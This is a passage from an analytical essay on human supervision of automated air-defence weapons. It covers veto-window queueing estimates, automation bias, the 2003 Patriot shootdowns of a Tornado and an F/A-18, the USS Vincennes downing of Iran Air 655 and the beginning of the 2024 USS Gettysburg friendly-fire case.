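The second column assumes that proposals arrive at random, independently of one another, and that none can wait for the operator. That is reasonable when the veto window is about as long as a review. The operator could review more proposals if the window were long enough for some to wait, or if they arrived at even intervals. The third column gives the upper limit, the most the operator could review. At exactly one proposal every 10 seconds, the operator could review them all, but above 6 a minute this is impossible even with perfect spacing.

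Real raids are likely to be harder to supervise than random arrivals, because attackers often time missiles to arrive together. If eight proposals appear at once with a 10-second window, the operator has time to review one. With a 30-second window, like the one in the MIT experiment, there would be time for three.

The 10-second review time is an assumption. Carretta and colleagues' participants needed between 4.4 and 9.9 seconds per munition, though they were choosing targets rather than looking for the computer's mistakes. With 5-second reviews, the reviewed share would be 67 per cent at 6 a minute and 50 per cent at 12.

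An operator who hurries does not necessarily stop more wrong engagements. Suppose that at 12 proposals a minute the operator gives up on each one after 5 seconds. The share of proposals reviewed rises from 33 to 50 per cent, but the chance of successfully vetoing a reviewed proposal drops from 0.45 to 0.21, because most responses in that example take longer than 5 seconds. The operator therefore stops about 11 per cent of wrong engagements instead of 15.

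More operators would help, but many would be needed. Telephone engineers use a formula by Agner Erlang to calculate what share of calls fail because every line is busy, and it fits this problem if each operator counts as a line. At 12 proposals a minute, two operators would review 60 per cent and four would review about 90 per cent. At 30 a minute, eight operators would be needed to reach 90 per cent. This assumes that each proposal goes straight to someone who is free and already knows the history of the track, which is hard to arrange for eight people watching the same airspace.

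The model also overestimates how reliably the operator reviews, because only being busy can prevent a review in it. In the MIT experiment, operators faced about one countdown box a minute plus the changes of plan, and drones spent far more time waiting for operators to notice a problem than waiting for them to finish with another drone.

However, the model treats the skipped proposals as a random selection, and an operator who knew which ones were doubtful could do much better. If one proposal in ten needed a careful look, a tempo of 30 a minute would include 3 doubtful ones, and the operator would review 67 per cent of them. Identifying them is difficult, because software can mark a proposal as doubtful when its evidence conflicts but won't mark an airliner that it has confidently classified as a missile.

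### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods doubt that an alarm can settle the supervisor's dilemma over when to step in. An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a threshold, and they argue that designers typically set the threshold so that the alarm comes too early or too late.

One of the invented incidents put to four controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot shows why no setting is comfortable. In it, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after beginning to climb, as rush-hour traffic approached its path.

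One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming traffic and space it five miles apart, but the others objected that nobody could suddenly take on that many aircraft. They considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but the ones behind might then do something unexpected. They also considered broadcasting a warning, but they could say little without knowing where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one of them asked whether they had to do anything at all.

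Dekker and Woods conclude that a supervisor has to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take away from the pilots, and that these decisions depend on each other. An early intervention has to be broad because it isn't yet clear which aircraft the problem will affect, while a late one has to be narrow because there is only time to instruct a few. They think training cannot remove this dilemma. Their evidence comes from a small group talking through incidents with no time limit, so it shows how people reason about these decisions but not how long the reasoning takes.

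A weapon crew has a similar choice between switching the whole system out of automatic fire when a friendly aircraft might be near and waiting to cancel a single engagement. Switching early slows the defence of the ship or city while the crew checks for a friendly aircraft that may not be there. Waiting preserves the defence, but someone must then catch the right proposal within its window. Judging by the model, this becomes unlikely at a few proposals a minute.

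Supervisors may also fail to learn from experience when to intervene. Dekker and Woods expect controllers to step in earlier after a close call. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was needed, so over time controllers drift back to stepping in late, until the next close call.

Dekker and Woods prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can investigate before the problem becomes urgent. For a weapon, that could mean displaying conflicting evidence about a track while the system is still classifying it, as when an object follows an air route but sends no IFF reply. The crew would then start diagnosing the problem before the veto window opened, and at a high tempo they would know where to look first.

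Another idea is adaptive automation, in which the system changes its level of automation as the workload changes. Experiments have found that it can improve performance and reduce workload. Cummings and colleagues warn that triggers chosen in advance will probably not handle unexpected situations correctly, and that operators differ in how much work they can manage. With a veto, there is also a risk in the switch itself. If the system moves from consent to exception when the operator is busy, the weapon starts firing by default when the operator can review the fewest proposals.

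### Do people cancel less often when the pace rises?

Armed forces do not appear to have published any data on how often crews cancel the engagements a weapon proposes, at any tempo. The nearest evidence is the MIT experiment, which had three operators in exception mode. Carretta and colleagues recorded hits, false alarms and planning times, but no overrides. Public evidence therefore does not show whether real crews veto less as a raid intensifies.

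Hospitals have much more data, but there the roles are reversed. When a doctor orders a drug, the computer may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning and go ahead. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate partly reflects good judgement.

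Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians to learn what makes them stop responding to reminders. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinician became 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders also reduced acceptance, but the researchers found no evidence that workload by itself had an effect. If the same holds for weapons, a crew whose system announces every engagement in the same way could learn to ignore the announcements, even when there is time to read them. The comparison is a stretch, because a clinician can usually return to a reminder at the next visit.

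People who supervise AI agents can approve each action or let the agent act and intervene when needed, and their behaviour changes with practice. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that newer users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users.

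As these users stopped approving each step, they used their veto more. They may have become better at spotting trouble, or they may have been giving the agent harder tasks, on which it made more mistakes. Like an override rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught. Programmers can also interrupt an agent at any point while it works, and can usually undo what it has done. A weapon operator can do neither once the veto window closes.

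## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies don't publish override rates, but official inquiries have examined a few engagements that somebody should have stopped. Two of them happened during the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The F/A-18 shootdown was only partly a failed veto, and the Tornado shootdown was perhaps not one at all, though writers on weapons often cite both as examples.

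### What the software decides and what the crew decides

Two people run a Patriot battery's engagements from a van called the engagement control station. According to course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and the tactical control assistant fires the missile and helps with information about the tracks. A battalion command post oversees several batteries and has its own tactical director.

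Before the crew assess a track, the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery. The software counts a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat.

The label also affects who may fire. In 2003 the rules allowed a battery to engage an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and automatic firing could be switched on for ballistic missiles. A wrong label could therefore remove a check as well as mislead the crew.

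Patriot uses management by consent in its semi-automatic mode and management by exception in its automatic mode. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, complains that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where the crew can influence an engagement once it is under way.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify an object. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left crews too little time to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal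 reports that Patriots in automatic mode had near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, but the Army still came out of it with great confidence in the system.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, is the fullest official account of the first shootdown. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

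The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

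At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The pilot had just begun to descend, and the descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched an interceptor, which hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

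Ground staff had tested the Tornado's IFF before take-off and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could not follow the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF because they did not know about the fault.

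The board concluded that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors and in several cases judged how much difference a safeguard would have made.

| Missing safeguard | The board's judgement |
|---|---|
| A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado | Would have prevented both the wrong label and the engagement |
| A delay before firing | The system would probably have relabelled the aircraft as its path changed |
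| A wider picture of the airspace | The crew would have been more likely to identify a friendly aircraft |
| Mode 1 codes in the battery | Their absence made the accident more likely |
| Classification criteria suited to Iraq's actual missiles | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world and should have been much tighter |

The judgement about Mode 1 is the least certain of these. If the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

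The Ministry does not name the battery's mode, but it describes a crew who decided to launch. If that is right, the Tornado shootdown was a failure of management by consent, and the two people in the van could have saved the aircraft by waiting.

Waiting would have felt unsafe, however, because if the symbol had been correct, the missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered general threats rather than how to spot a false alarm. Nothing on the screen contradicted the label, and their one independent check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm it.

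### The F/A-18

The second shootdown is harder to reconstruct because, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), the Army's inquiry reports are classified. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) The account below comes mainly from Hawley (2017), who wrote it after studying the case for the Army and talking to the officer who led its inquiry.

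After the loss of the Tornado, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the error to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

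The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of the flight and destroys it by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead picked up the F/A-18, which was nearby, and the interceptor destroyed it.

In 2007 Hawley gave a simpler explanation, that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In that case, a careful operator deciding whether to veto could have compared the track's height and speed with those of a jet. But if the track was false, it did not represent the aircraft at all, and checking whether the target was friendly would not have helped. Someone would have had to ask whether there was a target.

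The decisive step came before any veto window opened. With the launchers on standby, the system could not launch until a person acted, so automatic fire had in effect become management by consent. Consent came through an order to get ready, but the tactical director who gave it did not think he was approving a launch. He could have prevented the shootdown by withholding the order or asking about the mode first. The battery crews could have questioned the order if they had realized what it would do.

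After the order, a crew could still have stopped the engagement before launch, though Hawley gives no figure for how long that took, or someone could have aborted the missile in flight. The Army's board thought an abort in flight was realistic. It found that there was enough evidence after launch to end the engagement, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so.

Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the finding a case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence the board relied on. But even if the board was right, the last chance to save the aircraft came after the launch, and it depended on somebody doubting that the target was a missile just after everyone had prepared to shoot it down.

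### The ten-second figure

The operators in these cases are often said to have had only ten seconds to veto the computer. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) makes this claim about both shootdowns, citing a 2003 document from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which ran the Army's missile defences in the war.

No published primary source appears to confirm the figure. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper on how air-defence units performed, gives no decision time for either shootdown, although the same command's review of the war was one of its three sources. The only official figure in the public record of the Tornado's loss is one minute, from the Ministry of Defence.

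Hawley comes closest to supporting Cummings. In 2007 he wrote that the time to decide in the Tornado case was "less than 10 seconds". He gives no source for the number, though it may come from the Army inquiry documents he had read. He also uses it to show how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although he says in the same work that the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

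The two figures may measure different things. A crew trained to engage early could have had a minute available and used only a few seconds of it, or the ten seconds might be counted from a later point, such as the system's recommendation to fire. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

The claim has also changed as people repeated it. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the Patriot operator less than ten seconds "from target detection to kinetic contact". That is very unlikely. The Tornado was about 5.5 kilometres up, so an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second would have needed at least 5.5 seconds to reach it. That would have left less than 4.5 seconds for radar detection, software processing, the IFF query and the crew's response.

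The lesson depends heavily on whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had ten seconds or a minute. Under the earlier veto formula, about 80 per cent of responses arrive within 10 seconds and practically all within a minute. If the crew had ten seconds, a longer window might have helped. If they had a minute, they lacked information and any reason to doubt the label, and more time would have helped mainly by letting the aircraft change course.

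Cummings and colleagues' separate estimate of 15 seconds for Patriot's management by exception doesn't resolve this, because it describes the system in general and the window varies by target.

### Two out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion of Iraq. Hawley counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two engagements of friendly aircraft, which made up 18 per cent of the total. That rate led Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, to ask for a study of the human role in the failures.

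Eleven engagements are too few to establish how often Patriot makes mistakes. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent if the engagements were independent, but they were not, since they came from the same war and involved similar software. The error rate also leaves out friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries unharmed, so it does not measure the risk to a pilot.

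But it is the right kind of figure for someone deciding whether to veto, who needs to know how often a proposed engagement is wrong. The operator in the earlier example cancels 80 per cent of wrong engagements and 5 per cent of correct ones. Only 14 per cent of that operator's vetoes are justified when one proposal in a hundred is wrong, but 78 per cent are when two in eleven are wrong. If the crews had known the true rate, they would have had good reason to doubt the computer, but they had been trained to trust it.

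According to Hawley, earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach crew training. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* records that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw during the war. A crew that had heard about false missile tracks elsewhere could have been more suspicious of one on its own screen.

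Counts like this depend on attributing each loss correctly. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Early commentary blamed Patriot, but later reporting blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, and no published official inquiry appears to have settled the matter. If the later reporting is right, those losses don't belong in Patriot's record and aren't evidence about a veto, because the pilot made the decision to fire himself.

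### Hawley's diagnosis

Vane told the researchers that he was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

According to Hawley, the designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's known weakness in classifying tracks, but never tested that assumption. Over 25 years, the job gradually changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the training hardly changed.

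The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry criticized their training for emphasizing "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the board judged Patriot too lethal a weapon for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

*Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army source, supports part of this. Among the problems it lists is that units focused on passing a standard gunnery qualification, which limited their ability to carry out their actual missions. Soldiers also knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up and how these affected the air battle. A crew with that knowledge might have questioned both the overly broad missile criteria and the automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

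Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience people claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

He attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, which the laboratory experiments make plausible. But his evidence is a case study of two failures, with no comparison group of crews who doubted the system and held fire. In the Tornado case, the bias is also hard to separate from ordinary reasoning. Skitka's students ignored gauges that would have corrected them, while the Patriot crew sought more evidence with an IFF query and got a misleading answer. They could also have called the neighbouring battery, as a more suspicious crew might have done.

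Hawley has a personal stake in the diagnosis, because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. He says a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The 1992 version was unpublished, so outsiders can check only the 2005 revision. His view that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen" could also be hindsight, though less so than most such judgments, since he had made the argument eleven years earlier.

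Other causes were outside the crew's control. The IFF fault was in the British Tornado, and a working reply would have prevented the engagement whatever the crew believed. Missing communications equipment cut the battery off from people who might have recognized the aircraft. The software applied criteria that were too broad, and in the F/A-18 case it reported an object that wasn't there. Ding (2024) uses the two shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that military accidents often originate in software decisions made decades earlier.

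Hawley's diagnosis and Ding's theory are compatible. Both imply that better training gives a crew a chance to catch a false track produced by the software, but correcting the software protects every crew, including badly trained ones.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. He thinks the rule was impractical because a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for a unit to request and receive approval. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

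For the longer term, Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers would be the real decision makers, and that it expect more expertise of them. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also called for a more "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The Army wrote new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the faults the war had exposed. It also tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion level, which would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van. A larger team with a better view of the airspace would be more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft, but would also need time to share and discuss what it knew. The Army had to show that the new centre could make better decisions fast enough.

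Hawley reports that before a 2006 user test, soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that existing training did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. Those who requested its release to units nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

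Simulated shootdowns are weaker evidence than real ones, because testers deliberately create difficult situations and the soldiers in this test were poorly prepared. But the test was the Army's chance to show that it had solved the problem, and similar errors occurred three years after the war.

Hawley and Mares wanted crews to learn the routines first and then practise situations that the routines do not cover. They warned that replaying the mistakes of 2003 would not be enough, because the next battlefield would produce different ones. Crews also had to avoid swinging from blind faith in the computer to general mistrust. Hawley and Mares describe a twelve-stage certification programme in one Patriot battalion that progressed from basic to advanced skills. In 2007 Hawley regarded reforms like these as a promising start.

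By 2017 he was less hopeful. He thought the most important gain was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the system's classification of a track. The last change comes closest to a usable veto, because it gives a doubtful operator something specific to do.

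The amount of training had not grown much, however, and most changes were additions to older courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when operators faced unscripted events they hadn't practised. Hawley reported his own observations and gave no error rates, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

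### The Navy's approach

The Navy uses its own highly automated air-defence system, Aegis, on cruisers and destroyers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts the Army's approach to automation with the Navy's in a case study of how organizations can make automation bias part of their normal practice. It describes the Army's approach to Patriot as a bias towards the system.

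The Navy had reconsidered its training after one of its Aegis cruisers, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Hawley and Mares, it concluded from more than ten years of research that good decisions depend mainly on understanding the situation, and that only people with deep technical and tactical knowledge can build that understanding, however good their displays are. Crews therefore needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

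Patriot's training before 2003 lacked the same things. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, although researchers had discussed the case widely and Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system.

The services also differ in how many people are available to catch a mistake. An Aegis cruiser fights from a combat information centre, where a team of specialists works under the ship's senior officers, while a Patriot battery had two people in a van. The Army's proposed fire coordination centre was similar in concept to the Navy's. The difference in staffing makes it hard to tell how much of any Navy advantage comes from greater scepticism about automation and how much from having more, and more senior, people on watch.

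A fair comparison would also need the number of engagements each service has made and the share that were wrong, which for Patriot was two out of eleven. The Navy's practice looks better suited to catching the errors of 2003, but without those figures its results remain unproven. In 2024, long after the Navy had changed its training, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a friendly F/A-18.

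## Two Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. In both cases, people chose to fire. The shootdowns show how quickly a crew, its commanders and nearby ships can correct a wrong engagement once somebody has ordered it. They don't measure how well people use a veto, because neither crew was supervising a machine that fired by default.

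The evidence is better than for the Patriot shootdowns. Vincennes's computers recorded the engagement almost second by second, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony. The Navy released its investigation of Gettysburg in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out.

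### What Aegis does and how a crew can stop it

Aegis connects a warship's main radar, computers and missiles. The SPY-1 radar tracks many aircraft and missiles at once, and the computers store each one's position, height, speed and IFF replies. The ship's main weapon against aircraft is the SM-2 interceptor missile. The combat information centre is a dark room full of consoles and large screens.

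Crews can give the Aegis computers standing rules. One rule on Vincennes labelled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they were within certain limits of range and altitude and flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Other rules can let Aegis fire automatically at tracks that meet set criteria, which is management by exception. On Vincennes, however, only the captain and one other officer had authority to release weapons. The ship's one working short-range gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not fire until someone changed the setting.

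Aegis does not recognize aircraft types. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, emphasized this in his endorsement of Fogarty's report and called identification a matter for human judgement.

A crew can stop an engagement after launch. In the last part of its flight, an SM-2 homes in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. The crew can switch off that beam or order the missile to destroy itself. In US military usage, "cease fire" is an order to stop shooting. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles already in the air from hitting, if the equipment allows it.

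### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were firing on Iranian gunboats, some of which had earlier shot at Vincennes's helicopter. Four minutes into the fight, Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served Iran's air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Distance (nautical miles) | Height on the ship's computers (feet) |
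|---|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | Vincennes detects the aircraft | 47 | 900 |
| 6.49 | First radio warning | 40 | 4,000 |
| 6.50 | An operator reports an F-14 | 34 | 6,160 |
| 6.51 | Vincennes tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles | 28 | 7,000 |
| 6.52 | The captain lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile point | 20 | 10,000 |
| 6.53.45 | Reports of a descent begin at about this time | 15 | 11,000 |
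| 6.54.05 | The captain turns the firing key | 12 | 12,400 |
| 6.54.22 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship | 10 | 12,950 |
| 6.54.43 | The first missile hits | 8 | 13,500 |

All 290 people on the airliner died.

The crew's decision time depends on when the count starts. The Vincennes tracked the aircraft for just over seven minutes before the captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key, and he had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, after the aircraft came within about ten miles. Rogers believed that his defensive missiles would be less likely to hit at closer range, so he could not wait much longer.

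Rogers was also fighting a gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment around the combat information centre. He kept his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and listened to his air-warfare adviser for everything else.

### A climbing airliner and a diving fighter

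The aircraft on the ship's tapes behaved very differently from the one the crew described.

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Also Mode II with a code they associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, in several accounts to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |
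| Path | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Veering off into an attack |

The F-14 label probably came from a Mode II reply from another aircraft. When the identification operator selected a track, his IFF unit received replies from that spot, but the spot did not move with the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the unit could have picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The reply appeared only briefly, and the ship's main system never recorded it for this track, but the large screen soon showed the aircraft as an F-14.

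The crew had made one good check, which was to look for the aircraft in the published airline schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor who looked reported that no flight was due. The room was dark, the schedule involved a time-zone change, and flight 655 was late.

The aircraft's height was easier to verify. The large screens could not display it, but each operator could read it as a number on a small display at their console. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began announcing that it was descending. He had been using every gap on the internal voice circuit to report on the aircraft, because he feared that his commanders were forgetting about it during the gunfight. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. He later told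 investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

The adviser on Vincennes never looked at the computer's answer, so he did not compare it with his colleagues' and reject it. Some writers nonetheless describe the case as algorithm aversion.

### How expectation beat the data

Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed that stress had led the petty officer to commit "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once he was convinced he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, he unconsciously changed new information to fit.

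This is plausible but hard to test. The experts reached their view after the hearings, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". He also suggested that the petty officer may simply have mixed up two numbers on his display, or called out falling distances that others heard as falling heights.

Roughly ten people on Vincennes recalled the aircraft descending or flying below 8,000 feet before the missile hit it, but their accounts were not all independent. One of them had no height reading at his console and was repeating what he had heard. Several remembered 7,800 feet, a height the airliner passed through about 33 seconds after the missile struck it. They probably misremembered a reading from after the shot as one from before it.

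The speed of about 450 knots may have another source. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131 when its computers matched the track with one from the frigate USS Sides. A few minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and one of Vincennes's fire controllers briefly selected its track. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's speed. Fogarty concluded that the data link never carried two aircraft under the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number. Nothing in the timeline shows that such a mistake reached Rogers.

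Each mistake made the next easier to believe. Vincennes sent five of its nine warnings on a military distress frequency, and addressed some of those to an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian fighter". It sent the other four on the civil distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to it because he was climbing and had two sets of controllers to talk to. The crew took his silence as a sign of hostility, as the Patriot crew later did with the Tornado's missing IFF reply.

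### The people who had doubts

Some people nearby read the situation correctly or suspected the truth. At about 6.51, about three minutes before the launch, an officer on Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. There was still time to look at a console, but nobody followed up.

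USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was not using a fighter's radar, and he did not think the F-14 was much of a danger to ships. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Two of his crew had read the first aircraft's IFF code and concluded that it was probably a pilgrim flight to Mecca. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Sides had just come under Vincennes's tactical control, and the timeline records no message from Sides disputing the F-14 label.

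The captain of Sides had an easier job, since nobody was shooting at him and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. But the comparison shows that a crew could reach the right answer in the same few minutes with similar information.

Rogers had also asked his headquarters in the Gulf to approve the engagement, and they agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. They had no usable live data link, so they had only Vincennes's account to judge by. This was formally management by consent. The approving officer had about three minutes to change his mind, but he had no independent information that might have led him to.

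Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also thought Rogers would have treated an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield as hostile even without the F-14 label.

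Crowe was right that no single correction would have proved the aircraft harmless, but Rogers was given several wrong facts. He was told that an F-14 had left the airway and was diving at him while gaining speed. If he had heard that an aircraft with a civil IFF code was climbing steadily inside an airway, he would have had much more reason to wait a few more seconds or ask Sides for its view.

### After the key turned

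The first missile hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key. The missiles stayed on the ship for the first 17 seconds, partly because launching took several more steps at the consoles. The officer who had to select the weapon had already pressed the wrong buttons several times, and another operator had requested a guidance radar more than 20 times without getting it. The missiles then flew for 21 seconds.

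The timeline contains no order to stop during that time. Given the response times in the earlier veto formula, more than 99 per cent of people who had spotted the error would have responded within 38 seconds, but nobody with the power to stop the missiles had spotted it.

The crew had still not corrected its account hours later. At 7.19, Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. President Reagan announced the loss of the airliner later that day and called the shooting "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). The ship's written report, timed at 16.30, still described the aircraft as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, although the tapes on board showed otherwise.

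### Gettysburg and the jets it did not recognize

In December 2024 Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, was responsible for coordinating the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships around it, which were fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. At 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), it fired an SM-2 at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was coming in to land on the carrier. About a minute later, it fired another at a second Super Hornet. The first missile destroyed its target after the two aircrew ejected, and the second missed.

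A jet on its landing approach flies low and straight towards the carrier, much like an anti-ship cruise missile, and the Gettysburg's crew believed they were shooting at cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times, which both quote the investigation at length, the crew had lost most of its ways of telling jets from missiles.

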